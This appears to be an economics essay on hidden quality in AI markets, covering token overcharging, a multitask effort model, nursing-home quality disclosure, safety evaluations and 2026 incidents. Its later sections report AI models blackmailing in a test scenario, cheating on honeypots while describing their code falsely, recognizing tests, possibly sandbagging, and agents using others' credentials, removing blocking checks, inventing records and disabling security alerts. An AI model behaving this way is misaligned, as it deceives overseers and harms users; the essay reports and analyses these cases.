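Sellers could overcharge even for text that customers can see. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) explains that a model can often split the same word into tokens in several ways. For example, "overcharge" could be one token or "over" followed by "charge". Because the customer sees only the finished word, a seller paid by the token can earn more by reporting a longer version, and the customer cannot prove that the report is false. If the seller also had to show how likely the model was to choose each token, unusual splits would stand out, and finding the longest version that still looks plausible is a hard computing problem. But the paper presents a quick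 approximate method that would let a seller overcharge significantly without raising suspicion.

The paper proposes charging per character, since a word has the same number of letters however the model splits it into tokens. That would remove the incentive to misreport tokens for visible text, but not for hidden reasoning, where customers cannot count the characters either. The paper shows that sellers could profit from misreporting, but it does not show that any of them misreport.

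### Accident, moral hazard or adverse selection

Few of these cases are pure examples of moral hazard.

| Case | Did the developer intend it? | What customers could see | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Unknown | Different answers | Undecided |
| Claude faults, 2025 | No | Odd errors | Accident |
| ChatGPT rerouting, 2025 | Yes, for safety | The model's name, if they asked | Partly hidden substitution |
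| Codex rerouting, 2026 | Yes, for safety | Logs at first, notices later | Partly hidden substitution |
| Claude Code effort, 2026 | Yes, for speed and token use | A pop-up, but not the loss of quality | Some moral hazard |
| Claude Code caching and length, 2026 | Only the savings, not the harm | Forgetfulness, worse code | Accident |
| Fable 5 limits, 2026 | Yes, to prevent misuse | Nothing in the answer itself | Moral hazard in form, though not to cut costs |

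Accidents can involve moral hazard too, because their number depends on how carefully the seller tests, which buyers also can't see. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests. Seven months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The later faults were in Claude Code, a different product, and were hard to reproduce, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But a developer would have had a stronger reason to find the faults sooner if its customers could measure quality exactly.

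None of these cases is adverse selection, because none shows better sellers losing business to worse ones. They could still contribute to it if customers came to expect unannounced cuts in quality from every developer and paid all of them less.

### What made developers reverse course

Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the Fable 5 limits after about a day, fixed the caching fault after 15 days and reversed the lower effort setting after 34 days. Critics could object to the Fable 5 policy immediately because Anthropic had written it down, but nobody outside Anthropic could have described the caching fault until enough users had run into it and compared their experiences. Public measurement helped even when it was imperfect, and Anthropic said that users who posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

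Customers who leave also put pressure on a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions, but the cancellations were not visible in Anthropic's total sales. According to Nolan's article, the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, so it grew quickly through the weeks when Claude Code was at its worst. Some of the new customers had come for unrelated reasons, such as sympathy with Anthropic in its dispute with the U.S. Department of Defense, and revenue might have grown faster without the complaints.

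Reputation matters more when customers can switch to a competitor. The 2025 faults coincided with the release of GPT-5, which the programmer Simon Willison described in a September 2025 post as the first truly competitive alternative to Claude. But switching requires a company to rewrite instructions it tuned to one model, test the results and retrain its staff, and it may suspect that the new supplier also changes its models without notice.

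Suppose a developer can save a total of $5 per subscriber by cutting computing time before complaints force it to stop. Suppose also that 10 percent of subscribers notice the cut, and that each one who leaves costs the developer $120 in future profit. If switching were free, everyone who noticed would leave, and the developer would lose $12 per original subscriber to save less than $5. If only a third of them find switching worth the trouble, the developer loses $4 per original subscriber and the cut is profitable. Even fewer would leave if they were unsure whether the decline was real, so contradictory benchmarks and confident denials help the developer.

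Companies that already use several models, as nearly half the firms in Demirer and colleagues' Azure data did, are better protected against a model getting worse. A firm with a second supplier and a saved set of its own tasks can rerun those tasks after every update and move work to the other supplier within days. Someone with a single chat subscription would have to rely on other users' complaints, and in early 2026 Anthropic itself took weeks to tell those complaints from ordinary grumbling.

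## How hidden quality can fall while visible quality rises

AI models score higher than a year ago on the qualities buyers can measure, and the price of any given score has fallen. When Claude Code got worse, customers noticed within weeks because it failed at work they could check. None of this shows what has happened to the qualities they cannot check, such as a model's goals. Unraveling may affect only those qualities. Developers would then compete hard on coding, speed and price while spending less and less on work that customers never see.

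### A model with two kinds of effort

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort (researchers' time and computing power). It spends c units on capability, which buyers can measure, and h units on hidden quality, such as checking how the model behaves in situations that customers rarely meet. The product is worth 2√c + 2√h to a buyer. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, so quadrupling either one only doubles the value it adds.

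The developer earns the full value of capability but only a fraction, d, of the value of hidden quality, because buyers cannot see how much they are getting. It therefore splits its effort between capability, c, and hidden quality, h, to maximize 2√c + 2d√h. Moving one unit of effort from hidden quality to capability adds about 1/√c to its reward and subtracts about d/√h. The developer stops moving effort when the gain equals the loss, which gives √h = d√c, or h/c = d².

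| Total effort | d | Effort on capability, c | Effort on hidden quality, h | Value to the buyer | Value with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 37.9 | 40.0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 192.3 | 7.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |

From the top row to the bottom, the industry's effort doubles and the buyer's value rises from 26.8 to 33.3, but effort on hidden quality falls by more than 60 percent. The buyer also loses more from the poor split of effort, which wastes 17 percent of the possible value, up from 5 percent. A researcher who tracked only capability and price would think the market was thriving.

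If d had stayed at 0.5, doubling total effort would have doubled h to 40, so growth alone does not cause the fall. For h to end up below its original 20, d has to drop below one third. An increase in the number of developers could lower d. If buyers cannot tell developers apart on hidden quality, they pay each one for the group's average. With n developers, one that improves its own model raises that average by only 1/n of the improvement, so d equals 1/n. Going from two developers to five would take d from 0.5 to 0.2. However, real buyers know developers by name, and a good reputation can keep d well above 1/n.

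So far no seller has left the market, and the fall in h is moral hazard. But a developer that insists on an even split gives up reward. In the market with d at 0.5, it could gain 1.1 by copying its rivals. In the market with d at 0.2, it could gain 4.8, although its product is worth 40 to buyers and theirs only 33.3. If it needs the extra reward to pay for its next model, it must either lower its standards or leave, and leaving would be the process Akerlof described.

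In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay someone who does several jobs when some are easier to measure than others. In their model, the burden on the worker depends mostly on total effort across all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. This explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. One of their examples is a South Carolina teacher who passed out the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Customers cannot pay an AI developer a fixed wage, and the developer wins their business mainly on what they can measure.

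### When the result fails

Whether the buyer is better off depends on how much hidden quality matters. If it matters three times as much as buyers assumed when they set the developer's rewards, the value to the buyer falls slightly, from 44.7 in the top row to 44.4 in the bottom row. A factor of three is implausible for someone who uses a model to rewrite emails. It is more plausible for a company that gives an agent access to its servers, because one act of sabotage could cost the company more than years of better coding had earned it.

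Effort must also be scarce. If developers could buy any amount of effort at a constant price, they would add it to each quality until another unit cost more than it earned, and a bigger reward for capability would not reduce the effort they put into hidden quality. Computing power, at least, is scarce in the short run. Gan (2026) models competition between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and assumes that serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips.

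Finally, some work improves both visible and hidden quality. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and probably also easier to control. Suppose each unit of effort on capability also adds a tenth of a unit to hidden quality. Hidden quality is then 18.4 in the market with 100 units of effort and d at 0.5. In the market with 200 units and d at 0.2, the developer stops working on hidden quality directly, but hidden quality rises to 20, all from work on capability. A cut in dedicated safety staff is therefore weak evidence that a model's hidden quality has fallen.

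### What nursing homes did when the government graded them

Nursing homes are a real case where buyers suddenly saw some qualities but not others. In April 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the U.S. health insurance program for older people, launched the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which published selected quality scores for homes in six pilot states and then nationwide. Inspectors already checked homes on about 190 points, but families found the results hard to compare, so the agency turned some of them into simple measures, such as the percentage of residents who need help with daily activities. Visits to its web pages on nursing home quality increased tenfold.

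*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) reports that nursing homes' scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand became sensitive to changes in the published scores, which gave homes a reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources for care, so they seem to have shifted effort rather than reduced it, as the developer does in the model.

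Nonprofit nursing homes improved on the published measures and slipped on the others about as much as for-profit homes did. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found this in a sample of 4,244 for-profit and 1,035 nonprofit homes, using the months in 2002 when only the pilot states had published scores. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished measures. Some AI developers also claim a public mission. Although a nursing home is a very different business, this result is a reason not to accept such a claim as proof of hidden effort.

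Lu warns that shifting effort toward published measures need not lower overall quality. If those measures matter most to residents, the shift may be a good use of limited resources. Other researchers who studied the same program found instead that unpublished care improved, mainly at homes that did well on the published scores. Better routines may carry over from one kind of care to another, like the by-product in the model.

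*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on a central inspection of nursing homes, reports that homes respond strongly to the inspection in several core areas of care, but that nearly all of the responses disappear as soon as it ends. The inspection ratings are therefore a poor measure of a home's usual quality, though they do predict which homes are better than others. Evaluating AI models on a known date might likewise rank developers correctly while overstating the usual quality of all their models.

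Even a published score can mislead if the seller supplies the data. The federal website that rates nursing homes from one to five stars relies on quality measures that the homes largely report themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites earlier findings that homes nationwide substantially underreported at least some of these measures. AI developers run and publish many of their own safety tests, so outsiders face a similar problem.

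Hidden changes in quality may be harder to study in AI. Lu could study the aspects of care that weren't published because inspectors had recorded them, and anyone willing to spend the time could have looked them up. No comparable record exists of how well successive AI models did on qualities that nobody measured at release.

### An experiment with an incomplete quality label

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues put buyers in the position the model describes, where they could see one quality but not another. The 330 participants, recruited online, judged whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide alone or delegate to an AI system.

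The data-quality score represented how well a system would perform outside its tests. Lemons always had poor data, and the study's payoffs imply that they were right only 15 percent of the time, against 90 percent for good systems. (One passage gives 15 percent as their error rate instead, which would make them nearly as accurate as good systems.) With partial disclosure, participants saw only the accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for one lemon in three.

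The researchers compared participants with a buyer who uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Only lemons have low accuracy scores, so this buyer considers only high-scoring systems. When the pool has six lemons, two of them have high scores, as do the four good systems, so a high-scoring system has a 4/6, or 67 percent, chance of being good.

Whether to delegate to a system depends on how well people would do alone. A correct decision earned 30 coins, and the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55 percent of the time, earning an average of 16.5 coins per decision. A good system would earn them an average of 27 coins and a lemon 4.5. Delegating to a system with a 67 percent chance of being good would therefore earn 19.5 coins on average, 3 more than working alone.

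| Lemons in the pool of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Gain from delegating, no scores | Gain from delegating, accuracy scores | Gain from delegating, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.75 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 66.7% | −3 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 25% | −9.75 | −6.4 | 10.5 |

These figures are in coins per decision and follow from the stated payoffs. The study's table matches them only for six lemons, but the signs and the best strategy are the same in every case. With three lemons, a buyer should always delegate. With six, delegating pays only if the buyer can see accuracy, and with nine, only if the buyer can see both scores. Delegating without seeing any scores pays as long as fewer than 47 percent of systems are lemons, and seeing accuracy scores raises that limit to 72 percent.

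Erlei and colleagues had predicted that people would delegate more when they knew more, but showing real participants accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often they delegated. Participants who saw the scores did pick lemons less often in all three markets, which explains the higher earnings in the markets with three and six lemons. This effect weakened as lemons became more common.

Participants found out after every decision whether it had been right, but they kept overestimating the number of lemons when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. Participants who saw both scores still kept about four in ten decisions for themselves and lost an average of 147 coins by doing so, nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

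For sellers, these results would have meant that accuracy scores move business from low-scoring lemons to high-scoring systems. The scores would not have rewarded good data, since a high-scoring lemon looks the same as a good system. In the two-attribute model, d is zero for data quality. A lemon's seller could do as well by raising its score as by fixing its data, and the score would stop being useful once enough sellers had raised their scores without fixing their data. With six lemons in the pool, delegating to a high-scoring system is still worthwhile if three of the lemons have high scores, but not if four do.

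The researchers calculated that last step rather than observing it. They fixed prices, and the experiment had no real sellers, so nobody could cut quality, raise a score or offer a discount. The "price" of an AI system was the income that participants gave up by not deciding themselves. The researchers also drew a new pool of systems after every decision, so no seller could build a reputation and no participant could stay with a system that had worked.

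The experiment is weaker evidence about a model's goals than about its accuracy. Participants learned within seconds whether an answer was right, whereas a customer may never learn whether a model would misuse its access to company files. Participants also knew how often a lemon had a high score, which no buyer of a real AI model knows for any safety test. Only 30 people took part in the condition with both scores, all in the market with nine lemons. Erlei and colleagues note that if lemons were defined by safety, users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

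### Whether goals can make a model a lemon

To the extent that developers know as little as their customers about a model's goals, strict adverse selection does not apply to those goals. A developer cannot withhold its safe models and sell the others if it does not know which are which.

Developers know how much work they have put into safety. Suppose that careful safety work costs $5 per customer and lowers the chance that a model causes serious harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the harm would cost the customer $100, the work is worth $8 to the customer, who would gladly pay for it if it were visible. If the customer can't see the work, the developer can skip it and keep the $5. This is moral hazard, and it can happen even if the developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

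A customer learns little about a developer's care when its model causes no harm. If half of all developers are careful, the absence of harm raises the probability that this developer was careful from 50 to only 52 percent. Harm lowers that probability to 17 percent, but the customer learns this only after the damage has occurred.

A developer may not know about a model's flaws because it put little effort into looking for them. If it never tests for hidden goals, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. If it would have to publish bad results, it has a reason not to run the tests, and buyers cannot conclude from its silence that it found a problem.

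Adverse selection may still operate between developers, even if it does not operate between models. Some developers' managers may be willing to give up profit for safety, and they know this about themselves. If customers pay every developer the same price, a careful developer earns $5 less per customer than its rivals and may shrink, sell itself or change its managers. Models' goals would then get worse because careful developers leave, even though no developer could see the goals of any model.

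### Harm to outsiders and the race to be first

Safety could be low even if buyers saw everything. Suppose the customer bears only $20 of the same $100 of harm and strangers bear the other $80, for example because criminals use the model to attack other companies. The safety work still prevents $8 of expected harm for $5, but it is worth only $1.60 to the customer, who will not pay $5 for it. Economists call the harm to strangers an externality. Better information for customers would leave most of the problem in place.

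In the two-attribute model, fully informed buyers reward both qualities in full, and the developer divides 100 units of effort evenly between capability and hidden quality. If hidden quality is worth as much to outsiders as to buyers, the best split for society would be 20 units for capability and 80 for hidden quality.

Racing is a separate cause of low hidden quality. Developers may expect a large prize for reaching some level of capability first, such as a dominant market position, on top of what customers pay today. If that prize doubles the reward for capability, a developer with fully informed customers will choose 80 units of capability and 20 of hidden quality. A developer that is not racing and has a d of 0.5 will choose the same split, so low safety spending alone is not enough to identify the cause.

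Gan studies racing in a model where customers play no part in labs' choices. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, with the share for safety research fixed at 5 percent. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of it cuts the risk at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore reduces danger in Gan's baseline, because the labs reach each level knowing more about safety. But a lab that slows down alone may lose the prize. Each lab also ignores part of the danger that its own speed creates, since a catastrophe would wipe out its rivals as well.

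In the baseline, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research shares would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would cut the chance only to 53.6 percent.

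These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match. The finding that the contest explains much of the speed therefore follows partly from this assumption. The model also leaves out harm to anyone but the labs, so it understates the case for a common rule if outsiders would suffer too.

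| Cause of low safety | What goes wrong | If buyers could see everything | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Careful developers earn less and leave | Careful developers would stay | Credible proof of quality |
| Hidden effort | Developers skip work that customers would pay for | Developers would do the work | Audits, warranties |
| Harm to outsiders | Customers will not pay to protect strangers | Little would change | Liability, taxes, safety rules |
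| Racing | Speed wins a prize beyond what customers pay | Developers would still race | A limit that binds every developer |

Audits can address one cause of the problem without addressing others. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan finds that the audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. Audits might also do little about harm to outsiders. In the example in which strangers bear $80 of the harm, an audit that every customer trusted would let a careful developer charge only $1.60 more, which is $3.40 less than the work costs.

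## Testing goals and safety: what the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Testers infer a model's goals from what it does. They set up a situation in which a bad goal would lead to bad behavior, run it many times, and count how often the bad behavior occurs. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

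A test like this measures how often a model misbehaves in one scenario. A model that leaves the fictional engineer alone may still misuse its access to a real company's files. Nobody knows how to combine rates from different scenarios into a score for the model's goals. Testers can measure whether a particular kind of bad behavior gets rarer from one model to the next, and can try to check whether the decline carries over into ordinary use.

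### What system cards contain

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A blog post from May 2025, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, traces the idea to the researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted something like a nutrition label for AI, with the same entries for every product. Competition has led developers of the leading models to say little about design and training data and to fill the cards mostly with safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and the model's welfare. Unlike food makers, who can't choose which nutrients to list, AI developers choose their own tests, run them and decide what to publish.

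Anthropic reports that its models are mostly becoming better aligned. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. Sonnet 5 was harder to misuse, took fewer risky actions unprompted, and invented facts and flattered users less. But it was slightly easier to lead astray with harmful standing instructions, and it refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In July it reported further improvement for Opus 5, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*. OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model available, but the industry has no agreed measure of alignment to support that ranking.

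Some of the most important entries in a card are judgments rather than measurements. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as low, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. He disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, although that estimate was for a different internal model. More broadly, he complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data but does not say in advance what result would cross a threshold.

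Figures from successive cards can rarely be compared directly. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with one earlier model and Mythos 5 with others, and developers replace tests that have become too easy or too obviously artificial. For example, one card might show that a new model deceives testers in 10 percent of runs, down from 20 percent for its predecessor. The next card might use a harder test, on which that same model deceives testers in 30 percent of runs and its successor in 15 percent. Each model deceives testers less often than the one before it, even though the figure reported for the newest model is 15 percent, up from 10 in the previous card.

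### Comparisons on the same test

A few comparisons give different models the same test. According to *Overview*, an outside guide to the Mythos Preview card, the model took destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for a model two generations older. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of a model, went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time to almost never.

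If the first figure is right, the newer model is about 30 times less likely to take a destructive action on a given task. The same guide calls Mythos Preview both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because customers give a more capable model longer jobs and wider access. If they gave it 30 times as many chances to do damage, it would take about as many destructive actions as before, and each might be worse.

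One outside comparison shows how much a result can depend on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two successive Anthropic models on a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. In half of the comparison, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating rate, original instructions | Cheating rate, with the added sentence |
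|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 had probably improved, since it cheated less than its predecessor with or without the added sentence. But the measured improvement was 23 points with the original instructions and 46 with the added sentence, so a developer whose tests were easy to recognize would have reported twice as much progress.

Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so convincing that peralice first thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged it, but a closer look showed that it had described its own code falsely. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system. peralice estimates that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does,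 but calls the study, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the estimate is right, Anthropic mostly reduced the kind of cheating that honeypots detect, much as the nursing homes improved the scores that families could see.

Safety comparisons between developers are also becoming possible. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Adverse selection requires such differences, because it works by driving the safer models out of the market. But one round of measurements cannot show whether the gaps are widening.

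### When models recognize tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing difficulty of testing models before release among the main developments of the previous year, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also do this, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also raised the possibility that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

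Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs it treats as real work and in 5 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 40 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in 14 percent of runs. If the next model has the same two rates but recognizes 80 percent of tests, they will see it in 8 percent. The card would show a large improvement, although both models behave the same way in real use.

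*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found the opposite bias. It compared how well six models respected warnings they came across during a task, both in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, with the real cases taken from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

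The models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they knew they were being tested. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for models that thought it tested resistance to prompt injection. This is presumably because a model on guard against planted instructions will ignore a genuine warning. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose greatly raised their success rate, and telling them the wrong one greatly lowered it.

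This may also explain the honeypot result, since the sentence that peralice added hinted at what the benchmark measured. OpenAI's evidence is limited because the test cases only approximately matched real ones, the sample was only six models, and only the company can see the records. But together the two studies show that test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the model and the test, so readers of a system card cannot mark its results down by a standard amount.

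### What the AI Safety Index grades

Developers' safety efforts might be easier to measure than their models' behavior. The most prominent attempt to measure them is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, which together contain 37 indicators. The institute's staff collect the evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert grades only the areas he or she knows and decides how much each indicator matters. The grades are averaged within each area and then across the six. An A counts as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

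The Future of Life Institute has published four editions, which it dates to November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026. For the first edition, the IEEE Spectrum report quoted in a forum thread, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, gives only Anthropic's exact grade and Meta's failure. The other four companies got D+ or lower.

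| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
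| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points in July 2026. If five experts graded each area, OpenAI needed two of their thirty grades to be one step higher, such as a B instead of a B−, to keep its C+. The institute had also added a panelist and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, since the previous edition. DeepSeek's score fell by at least half a point, which is harder to attribute to chance.

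Critics object that the index grades paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in production. Only four of the index's 37 indicators are results of models on safety tests, and they would make up about 7 percent of the overall score if every indicator in an area counted equally. Another indicator records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. The four companies that did not reply in 2026 (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. Buyers in Grossman's model would take that silence as a bad sign, but a company may also not reply because it sees no benefit in answering an American nonprofit.

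According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral complains that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the controls they need. Axios also notes that prominent members of the panel share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Both points concern the grades more than the evidence behind them. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies say.

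Some of that evidence does concern effort. According to the panel, no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use, and it finished the testing after a period of broad use inside the company. The index has no indicator for the share of staff or computing power that a company devotes to safety, which would be the most direct measure of effort.

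Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, measures how open developers are about their models, not how safe the models are. Openness matters for a lemons problem, but how open a company is doesn't show whether its models are dangerous.

Inspections by outsiders with access to a company's internal workings would be better evidence than either index. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice models doing so. OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not suppress a finding because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes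 the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Weakened commitments

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped some form of commitment to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities, in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had retreated too.

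The companies publicly justify such conditions by arguing that stopping only works if everyone stops. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, every such offer requires several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that all can verify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar argument in August when he called for tools to help labs and countries coordinate.

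This argument has some force. Suppose a careful developer's models cause serious harm to 2 percent of customers and a careless rival's to 10 percent, and each has half the market. If the careful developer stops and its customers move to the rival, the share of customers harmed rises from 6 to 10 percent. However, a pledge to pause development doesn't require a company to stop selling the models it already has, so harm would rise only as customers left for the rival's newer models. The companies also don't say what would trigger a joint pause or who would decide when it could end. The institute warns that excusing a developer whenever its competitors do less encourages a race to the bottom.

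The rewrite made little difference to Anthropic's grades. The company kept its C+ overall and still had the best safety framework grade of the nine companies, a B−, because its document remained the most detailed. An index that rewards detail can give a company a good grade even after it weakens its commitments. But one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

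### Products held back

Over the same months, developers also held back products and paused training. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after the model acted without permission, and rebuilt its monitoring before resuming. In an August statement quoted by thezvi, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had slowed some training to strengthen security and had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

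In September, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reported OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around a block on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

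In Akerlof's market, owners of lemons are the most eager to sell. A developer that finds a serious fault in its own model and keeps the model off the market does the opposite, at some cost to itself. These cases are therefore the best evidence against the view that developers will sell faulty models whenever customers cannot detect the faults.

These delays and restrictions are weaker evidence than they look, because the faults might not have stayed hidden. An agent that exceeds its authority can delete files or break into other companies' systems, and customers would soon have found out. Companies would face much less pressure to hold back a model with a flaw that no customer could trace. Some restrictions were also not voluntary. The institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June. A delayed model can also still be released,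 as Anthropic's two new models were in November. Outsiders hear only about the products that companies admit to having held back, not about those that went on sale when a more careful company would have held them back.

### What the incidents of 2026 told buyers

Some hidden quality problems became visible when agents acted outside their authority. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the test. According to Infobae, OpenAI's own audits, in which other agents search for failures, found models that had used someone else's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, or invented records without telling the user. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include security alerts and turned them off.

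Few of these cases need a hidden hostile goal to explain them. In many, the model seems to have pursued its assigned task too single-mindedly or misread the limits of its instructions. Buyers still care about this behavior, and they could not have measured it from a sales page. The incidents moved part of it from a credence quality toward an experience quality, because customers now know which failures to look for in their own logs.

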